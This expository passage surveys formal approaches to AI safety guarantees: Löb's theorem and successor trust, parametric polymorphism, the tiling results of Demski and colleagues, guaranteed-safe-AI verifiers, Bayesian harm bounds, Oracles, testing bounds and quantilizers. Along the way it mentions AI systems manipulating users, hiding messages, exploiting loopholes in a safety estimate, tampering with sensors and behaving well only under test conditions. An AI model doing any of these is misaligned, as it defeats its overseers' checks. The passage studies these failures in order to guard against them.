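"Whatever T proves is true" is more general than line 2. The 2013 paper writes it with "for all φ", but it is a schema with a separate axiom, □φ → φ, for each sentence φ. A single axiom would need a variable in place of φ. Such a variable can stand for the text of a sentence but can't be asserted without a predicate "is true", and Tarski showed that arithmetic can't define such a predicate for its own sentences. Line 2 can be a single sentence because its variable ranges over actions.

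A theory can prove every instance of a general claim without proving the claim itself. Goodstein sequences, used earlier as an example of what second-order axioms can prove, show this. The first step in constructing one is to write a number in powers of 2, including the exponents, so 4 becomes 2². Replacing each 2 with 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, and replacing each 3 with 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41. The next numbers are 60 and 83. The sequence that starts at 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, but the one that starts at 4 takes more than 10¹²¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to reach 0.

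Every Goodstein sequence does reach 0. If we replace the base at each stage with the first infinite ordinal, the results get smaller at every step, and ordinals can't keep getting smaller forever. Let End(n) mean that the sequence starting at n reaches 0. Peano arithmetic has the following relation to this fact:

| Claim | Does Peano arithmetic prove it? |
|---|---|
| End(4), End(5) and so on, for each particular number | yes |
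| ∀n □End(n): Peano arithmetic can prove each case | yes |
| ∀n End(n): every sequence reaches 0 | no |

For a particular number, writing out the whole sequence is a proof, although a very long one. Shorter proofs follow a common pattern, and Peano arithmetic can verify that the pattern works for every n, which gives the second row. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it can't prove the third. What is missing is

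∀n (□End(n) → End(n)),

which has the same form as line 2. Peano arithmetic proves every instance of this sentence, because it proves every End(n), but it doesn't prove the sentence. The reason is nonstandard numbers again. In some models of Peano arithmetic there is a nonstandard n whose sequence never reaches 0, even though another nonstandard number codes a "proof" that it does.

A parent reasoning in Peano arithmetic could likewise know that a proof of safety exists for each action the successor could take, yet be unable to conclude that all of those actions are safe.

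### A descending chain of theories

The parent could accept line 2 as an axiom instead of proving it. It would then be reasoning in a stronger theory than its successor. To repeat this over several generations, let T₀ be Peano arithmetic with a description of the kitchen, and build T₁ by adding to T₀, for each formula φ(x), the axiom

∀x (□₀φ(x) → φ(x)),

where □₀ means "T₀ proves". Build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can prove that a successor using T₉ will act safely, and that successor can approve one using T₈. There is no contradiction with Löb's theorem, because no theory in the chain vouches for itself.

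The chain has two drawbacks. It ends with an agent that uses T₀, which can't approve any successor of this kind, and each generation recognises fewer safe actions than the one before. For example, T₁ proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but T₀ doesn't. If the safety of an action depended on that fact, a parent using T₁ could take the action but its successor, using T₀, couldn't.

Starting at a higher level allows a longer chain of successors, but the chain still ends. An agent that pools the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one theory can approve a first successor at any finite level, but the chain from that level is finite. The same happens at higher ordinals because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. A self-improving agent would therefore have to weaken its mathematics at every step.

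### Counting down from an unspecified number

The 2013 paper discusses several ways around this, including one by Benja Fallenstein called parametric polymorphism. The theory has an extra symbol κ, which stands for some natural number that nobody specifies. For each formula φ it has the axiom

□φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ refers to the new theory itself. If the theory proves something about κ, then the same thing holds of κ − 1, provided κ isn't already 0.

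Induction on the value of κ shows that these axioms are safe to use, provided the rest of the theory is true. They hold trivially if κ is 0. Suppose they hold when κ is some number k. Then everything the theory proves is true when κ is k. So if the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(k) is true, as the axiom for φ requires when κ is k + 1.

Now suppose each robot acts only if it has a proof that its action prevents fires for the next κ steps. The parent knows that its successor will have such a proof, so by the axiom it can conclude that there will be no fire for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.) If the parent also shows that its own step is safe, it has covered all κ steps, and building the successor meets its standard. The successor uses the same theory and can repeat the argument. Because κ could have been any number, someone outside the system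 can conclude that there will never be a fire.

This works because fire prevention can be divided into periods. It doesn't work for a goal such as "the table gets laid eventually". If the successor proves that the table will be laid, the parent can conclude only that it will be laid if κ > 0, and the parent's standard doesn't allow that condition. Mathematical conclusions are weakened in the same way. The theory proves that it is consistent if κ > 0, but when a successor relies on that result, its parent can conclude only that the theory is consistent if κ > 1. A 2013 note by Fallenstein, *Decreasing Mathematical Strength in One Formalization of Parametric Polymorphism*, concerns a loss of this kind.

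One reason not to want unconditional trust in a successor for goals like laying the table is that an agent could keep leaving the task to its successors. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a logical model in which naive approaches fail in one of two ways. Some don't let an agent justify even obviously safe changes to itself (the Löbian obstacle). Others let it put off an important task forever (the procrastination paradox).

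Suppose there is an endless series of theories, each of which proves the next one sound, and each robot uses the theory after its parent's. A robot may leave the table for its successor if it can prove that the table will eventually be laid. It reasons that its successor will either lay the table or wait, and will wait only if it can prove that the table will be laid later. Since the robot's theory proves the successor's theory sound, the robot concludes that the table will be laid in both cases, so it waits. Every later robot reasons the same way, so the table is never laid, and each robot has proved something false.

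### From proofs to expected utility

Demski has since lost interest in the approach through Löb's theorem. He thinks it is better to try to prove safety properties of the whole system, including that it will keep those properties, than to try to prove that every action satisfies a safety predicate. In his view, researchers should then check what happens if the proofs' assumptions are slightly false. He also prefers to model agents as maximising expected value, and thinks the probabilistic solutions look less suspicious than the logical ones. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

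On Abram Demski's view, a safety argument still needs universal claims, but it relies on different ones. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety, describes his research in *Abram Demski*, which acknowledges that nobody can prove absolute safety without assumptions. It calls instead for arguments that keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, attempt this for agents that maximise expected utility. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say an agent trusts another, such as its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to make any of a stated set of modifications to that agent when given the chance. An agent then only has to find that no available modification has a higher expected utility than leaving its successor alone, rather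 than prove that everything its successor does is safe.

Many decision theories fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45. An agent that updates on seeing heads will keep its $10, so before the toss it would want to turn itself into an agent that pays. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), introduced by Wei Dai, chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays the $10 and has no reason to modify itself.

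UDT 1.1, one of two versions of UDT, chooses a whole policy at once. For this version, Demski and colleagues assume only that any two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. Every policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. Choosing a whole policy at once is also unrealistic for a powerful agent.

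UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose the agent has to press a green or a red button on two occasions, and can't remember the first occasion during the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will press red on the other occasion with probability p, red is worth 5p and green is worth 10(1 − p), so it presses red whenever p is more than 2/3. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into one that uses UDT 1.1. A theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that such problems don't arise.

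### What the theorem still assumes about everything

The main theorem of Demski and colleagues is that, for every self-modifying action m available to an agent using UDT 1.0,

E(u | m) ≤ max E(u | a),

where u is utility, E is the agent's own expectation, and a ranges over the actions that don't modify the agent. It rests on five assumptions, all of which contain universal claims.

| Assumption | Ranges over | Requirement |
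|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | every self-modifying action | It changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't itself a self-modification |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | every self-modifying action | It is worth the same as pretending to make the change when the policy already includes the new response |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | every two different observations and every subset of the actions | Leaving one response to the agent's own best choice is worth at least as much as the best specific pair of responses |
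| Action Coordination | every two different observations | The agent is certain that the best response to one, chosen alone, is also the best in combination with the other |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | every observation | The agent is certain that it will choose the action with the highest expected utility, though it needn't know which action that is |

For example, suppose the robot could rewire itself today so that it will open the window if it smells gas tomorrow. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself when it would open the window anyway. Pretending can't be worth more than the best combination of a non-self-modifying action today and a response to gas tomorrow. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the robot can leave tomorrow's part of that combination to its later self without expecting to lose anything. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision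 Procedure then imply that its later self will choose that part without being rewired. So the robot can conclude that the rewiring is worth no more than the best action that leaves it as it is, without working out whether opening the window is the right response to gas.

Faith in Joint Argmax plays the same role as line 2 of the parent's proof, because it lets the robot rely on choices it hasn't yet worked out. Demski and colleagues regard it as a weakness and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, and the framework they cite for doing this consistently isn't computationally feasible. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

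The domains limit the theorem in several other ways. It covers only actions in a fixed set, and each self-modifying action must come with a list of the responses it changes. It therefore doesn't cover accidental changes that nobody has modelled, such as steam damage to the robot's memory. Modifications must also be certain to work. The conclusion allows the agent to modify itself when the expected utilities are equal. Because u can be any utility function, the theorem also applies to an agent with a harmful goal, which would have no reason to adopt a better one.

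An agent with limited computing power faces a further problem with "all", because it might believe a general claim but not its instances. Demski and colleagues want to give such agents beliefs through logical induction, which assigns probabilities to a finite but growing list of sentences. Some of the sentences that UDT needs are too long to be on the list when it needs them. Martín Soto proposed requiring that, to the extent that the agent believes ∀x φ(x), it also believes φ(c), even when φ(c) is too long to be on the list. The reverse happens in Peano arithmetic, which can prove every case of Goodstein's theorem but not the general claim.

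*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript that was online by June 2026, tries to weaken the assumption about chess-like foresight. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. For an agent that makes the same decision over many rounds and learns from the results, the manuscript argues that the average preference for self-modification tends to 0. One version of this result requires the choices at different observations to be independent in a certain sense. Another drops that requirement but has the agent try every relevant pair of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. This would be unsafe for an agent with dangerous actions available, such as a kitchen robot that could pour oil on a lit burner.

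An average that tends to 0 is also weaker than a claim about every round. An agent could prefer to modify itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is only 1,000 of the first million rounds, and the average would still tend to 0. Just one of those modifications might permanently remove a safeguard. The manuscript also keeps Limited Self-Modification and assumes that the agent and its successor share the same beliefs. It leaves open what happens when the successor forms its own beliefs, as a newly built robot would.

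## Specifications that check one action at a time or bound a probability

To trust its successor, the old robot had to prove something about all of the successor's actions before the successor took any of them. The robot's owner could settle for a program that checks each command just before the robot carries it out, or for a small probability of harm. Both are easier to achieve than a proof about all actions, but both still rely on a claim that begins with "for all".

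### Checking each output before it takes effect

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of designs with three parts. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that holds relative to the world model. No output the AI proposes takes effect until the verifier approves it.

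In their formal definition, the world model takes a state s and an action a and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the designers may not know the probabilities. For example, it may list several ways a person in the kitchen could behave without saying how likely each is, and the verifier must then approve the action for all of them. If we leave out the probabilities and let m(s, a) be the set of states that could follow, the verifier approves a in state s when

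∀s′ ∈ m(s, a) Safe(s′).

The quantifier now ranges over states of the world, and the verifier has to consider only the one action the AI has proposed. Suppose the robot proposes to turn up the burner under a pan of oil. The model predicts a temperature between 160 and 190 °C, and the specification forbids anything above 230 °C. The verifier can approve the command without knowing the exact temperature. As long as the model's predictions include everything that could happen, their imprecision may lead the verifier to reject a safe action but not to approve an unsafe one.

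Concluding that the robot never causes harm takes three premises:

1. Every output that takes effect has passed the check.
2. An output passes only if every state that the model allows after it is safe.
3. Whenever an output passes, the state that really follows is one that the model allows.

Designers can establish the second premise by proving the verifier correct. The successor that acts only on a proof had a similar design, but here people outside the system establish that the verifier is correct, so no theory has to prove its own soundness.

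In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the first premise "complete mediation", one of their design principles for computer security. It requires a system to check every access to every object. They also warned against reusing an old check's result, because permissions can change. Similarly, approval to heat a pan of water shouldn't carry over to a pan of oil. The premise is still a universal claim, but engineers can establish it by tracing channels instead of listing actions. They can confirm that every wire leaving the computer runs through the verifier, although unlisted channels such as heat and radio waves bypass the verifier.

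The third premise depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, which nobody can confirm by inspecting the model alone. The top level of their scale of world models needs no model, because the specification holds in all possible worlds. "No message contains the digits of the door code" can meet this standard, because it depends only on the message. A rule against harm rarely can, because for almost any command there is a possible world in which it does damage, such as one where somebody has wired the burner to a bomb. A world model excludes each such world by assuming that it is not the actual one.

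Small errors in the model add up over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy verified for n steps meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%.

Checking one action at a time can also leave the robot with no safe action. Suppose it safely lifts a pot of boiling water and then finds every surface occupied. It can't put the pot down safely, and refusing every command would leave it holding the pot until its arm fails.

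One remedy uses a simple backup controller. Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the kitchen safe from then on. The verifier approves an action only if every state it could lead to is in R, and otherwise hands control to the backup. If the robot starts in R, induction shows that the backup can always take over safely. The designers still have to prove in advance that the backup works from every state in R, but that proof doesn't involve the main controller, whose choices nobody can predict.

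### The dispute over feasibility, and the work in 2026

Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. One argued that a DNA synthesiser could never be provably safe, because predicting how dangerous a virus is would take a molecular simulation of an entire body. Supporters replied in 2025 that a cautious check needs much less:

∀v ∈ V ∀h ∈ H ¬Entry(v, h).

V is the set of proteins the virus's genes code for, H is the set of proteins on the surface of human cells, and Entry(v, h) means that v can use h to get the virus into a cell. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Both sets are finite, so the hard part is computing Entry reliably for every pair.

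Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued in a talk that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model. The supporters largely agreed, but said that their proofs concern the world model, not the weights. They also accepted that chatbots are a poor fit, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and suggested power grids and supply chains instead.

This did not satisfy the critics. One critic, who had attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when defending its feasibility, but about AI in general when defending its importance. Another asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that covers everything a person might do. The supporters are right that a model can be reliable without being precise. But Dalrymple and colleagues include household robots among their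 examples, and those robots can't avoid people. Nobody has shown a model of people that is broad enough to be reliable but narrow enough to let the robot do its work.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has a £59 million programme that began with this design. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme dropped a plan to fund specialised machine learning because Dalrymple, then its director, expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also cancelled a funding call for applications that control physical systems. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than open access through a chat interface, but concluded that developers were making high-risk AI openly available regardless.

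In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann states that timely international agreement on such "gatekeeper" designs has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools, which it will first apply to cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

This shift also changes the domain. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall. A proof about a firewall covers all the inputs the program can receive, which is a kind of domain that verification tools handle well. But the proof would not restrict anything else done by the AI that wrote the firewall.

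### A bound over all plausible theories

A designer who doesn't trust any single world model can give the verifier many. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start with a list of theories, one of which is true, though nobody knows which. Each theory assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Each also has a prior weight, and Bayes' rule increases the weights of theories that predict the data well.

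Suppose the robot proposes to leave a towel near the burner, and there are three theories. The figures are invented.

| Theory | Weight after the data | Probability of fire |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The weighted average is about 0.016. If the owner accepts risks up to 0.05, a verifier that uses the average will approve the action, although the risk is six times her limit if C is true. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. They rank the theories by weight and count one as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the theories above it. If α = 0.04, C is plausible because its weight of 0.05 is more than 0.04 × 1, so the verifier rejects the action. If α = 0.1, C is not plausible and the verifier approves the action.

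Let p be the prior weight of the true theory, and suppose α is smaller than δp. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory, for any proposed action.

1. If the data come from the true theory, the reciprocal of that theory's weight does not increase on average.
2. The probability that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of more than 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δp.
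3. The weights of all the theories add up to 1, so any theory with a weight of at least α is plausible. The true theory therefore remains plausible.
4. The highest probability of harm among the plausible theories is then at least the true one.

Because "at any time and for any action" comes after "with probability at least 1 − δ", the owner faces a single risk of at most δ that the bound ever fails, rather than a new risk at each step. The risk of harm that the bound permits still accumulates with every action.

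The verifier no longer has to identify the true theory, but the true theory must be on the list, and nobody has such a list for a kitchen. The designer must also know enough about the true theory's prior weight to choose α. An experiment by Bengio and colleagues used 1,024 possible reward rules with equal weights, so δ = 0.05 would require α to be below about 0.00005.

In the experiment, an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and an episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward was too high. The verifier rejected almost everything when α was very low, but when α was close to 1 it rejected little and explosions were frequent. Even a verifier given the true theory allowed many explosions if it accepted a risk of 0.1 per action. Taking that risk 25 times gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

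A practical system would have to estimate the bound with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimate. The exact bound holds for every action, no matter how the agent chooses. But an estimate that is accurate for most actions could still fail for the ones an agent finds by searching.

They also consider two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when a sensor records harm. The theories agree as long as the sensor works, so no data can distinguish them. If α is small enough, both probably remain plausible. The verifier can then reject even the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

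### Oracles with few answers or no readers

Another approach is to make the set of outputs small enough that someone can check all of them. An Oracle is an AI whose only actions are answers to questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warn that most Oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the answers. One of their two designs, the low-bandwidth Oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry.

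Suppose the owner asks the Oracle which of eight dates would be best for rewiring her kitchen, so the answer carries three bits. Before she switches the Oracle on, she can consider what she would do after hearing each date and remove any that would be dangerous. She has then verified ∀a ∈ A Safe(a) by checking each element of A, and the result holds however intelligent the Oracle is and whatever its goal.

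The guarantee weakens as she asks more questions. A hundred questions allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, sequences of answers. Checking each set of eight separately isn't enough if individually harmless answers can be dangerous in combination, as with the gas tap and the match. The guarantee also still depends on the claim about channels, because the time the Oracle takes to answer could carry additional bits.

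Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have suggested a similar limit for long outputs, in which an AI could hide a message. The verifier would require a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only submit that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Many practical tasks have more than one correct solution, so the designers would have to make the specification stricter until only one was left.

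The other design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the counterfactual Oracle, can give long answers. It chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* explains the mechanism, in which a subsystem occasionally hides the answer from the users. If the Oracle receives a score only on those occasions, which happen with probability e, the expected score of an answer a is

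e × E(accuracy of a | nobody reads a).

This formula doesn't include the readers' reactions. Suppose a bank asks how many customers it will lose next month. An Oracle that maximises accuracy might answer "nearly all" and cause a panic that makes the answer true. An unread answer can't cause a panic, so the counterfactual Oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) also proposes a version that hides the answer only in the model the machine uses for planning.

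This removes the incentive to manipulate readers without anyone having to list the manipulative answers, but it doesn't establish that every answer is safe to read. An accurate prediction of next year's chemistry journals, for example, might contain the recipe for a poison. The formula also requires that no hidden answer reach anyone through any channel.

### Replacing "all" with a probability

A developer who can't check every run of a system can try to bound the probability of a harmful one. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) calls a probability distribution over runs δ-aligned if a run drawn from it is consistent with human interests with probability at least 1 − δ. A 0.001-aligned system may have any number of harmful runs as long as their combined probability is at most 0.001, so finding one harmful run does not by itself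 refute the claim that the system is 0.001-aligned.

Testing can support a claim of this kind. Suppose a person watches m independent runs in a simulator and finds nothing wrong. If the true failure rate were above δ, the probability of such a clean record would be at most

(1 − δ)ᵐ ≤ e^(−δm).

The right-hand side is 0.05 when m = ln(20)/δ, or about 3/δ. So after m independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/m (the rule of three). For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1%.

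The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this particular system is safe. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If its developer changes and retests it after each failed test without improving it, it has about a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

Two universal assumptions remain. One is that the person judges every run correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine self-driving cars rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping to the legal speed. The cars stop until their passengers get out, then lock their doors and drive along the highway empty. Anyone watching would notice this, but an observer might not notice if a chatbot made people happier by gradually lowering their intelligence. In that case, any number of trials with no reported problems would prove nothing.

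Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that ordinary learning from data, such as learning to label images, is "non-strategic", whatever predictor it produces. The theorem covers every predictor only because the judge in the proof sees the examples but not the predictions. Since predictions don't change the examples, a judge who approves of the examples approves of every predictor, including one that labels poisonous mushrooms edible. They class the harm such a predictor does later as a side effect or misuse of technology.

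The second assumption is that every future run comes from the same distribution as the tests. Even when this is true, a small risk per action becomes a large risk over enough actions. If each action independently causes harm with probability ε, the probability that at least one of n actions causes harm is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Risk per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 1,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
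| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

If the failures aren't independent, the total risk is still at most nε. To keep the total risk over a million actions to at most 1% using this bound, the risk per action must be at most one in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming that takes about 300 million trials without a failure.

The bound no longer applies when the inputs change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene. This record is evidence about driving conditions during the test. If other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the failure rate may rise.

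An attacker can break the bound without changing the system. Suppose a system fails on one input in ten million. It has a 99.97% chance of passing 3,000 random trials, but an attacker who knows the input can make it fail every time. Dalrymple and colleagues mention hidden triggers that are cryptographically hard to find, and note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of prior testing. A system could also recognise the test conditions and behave well only under them.

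A weaker guarantee still holds after some changes in how likely each run is. If no run becomes more than k times as likely as it was during the tests, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of k. An attacker who always chooses the one bad input makes a bad run more likely by a factor too large for this bound to be useful, and a program that always takes the highest-scoring action can do the same.

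### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed an agent, called a quantilizer, that limits this factor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her proposal with the example of a program that must make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would crash the market if that made the most money. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, such as the actions people would take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution.

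For the plate-stacking robot, suppose people would act with the probabilities in the third column. The figures are again invented.

| Action | Plates in the rack | Base distribution | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash carefully | 5 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wash quickly | 7 | 38.9% | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| Run the dishwasher | 20 | 1% | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Tip the cupboard into the rack | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

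With q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of tipping out the cupboard, running the dishwasher and part of the probability of washing quickly. The quantilizer multiplies each of these shares by ten. It puts about 8.5 plates in the rack on average, compared with about 6 for people, but it is ten times as likely as they are to tip out the cupboard.

In general, the quantilizer takes an action a with probability Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Let c be any cost function that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

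Σₐ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ γ(a) c(a).

The expected cost of the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. The step from one line to the other requires c(a) ≥ 0, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

For example, let c be 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. If the base distribution causes a catastrophe with probability one in a million and q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most one in 10,000. It reaches this limit if all the catastrophic actions are in the top 1%. A maximiser would certainly cause a catastrophe if a catastrophic action scored highest.

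The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designer doesn't need to know which one describes the harm she cares about, or list the harmful actions. She does need a base distribution γ with a low expected cost. An action with a base probability of 0 never occurs, so γ works partly like a list of permitted actions.

Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. Ten thousand independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, lead to at least one catastrophe with probability 63%. If harm depends on a whole sequence of actions and the robot quantilizes each step separately, the probability of a particular sequence of T steps can rise by a factor of (1/q)ᵀ. With q = 0.01, three steps allow a factor of a million, so a base risk of one in a million gives no guarantee. Quantilizing over complete plans, with a single draw, keeps the factor at 100, but the robot then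 needs a base distribution over plans.

Several objections concern the base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends a result about power-seeking to quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. Roughly, for most utility functions, such an agent is at least as likely to choose from a set of outcomes that leaves many options open as from a smaller set. Choosing uniformly among a robot's possible commands is very different from acting as a careful person would, so the result is mainly an argument against uniform base distributions.

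Another critic argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser whose strategy must fit into about log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 0.01, the limit is 6.6 bits, comparable to that of a low-bandwidth Oracle that can give one of 100 answers. A smaller q lets the agent find better strategies but weakens the guarantee at the same rate.

It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer, and a participant in a discussion on the research organisation Forethought's newsletter called training one an open problem. If the designers train a model to imitate people, the model's mistakes become part of the base distribution. Suppose people would never pour oil on a lit burner, but the imitation does so once in a million times. If that action scores highly, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it once in 10,000 times.
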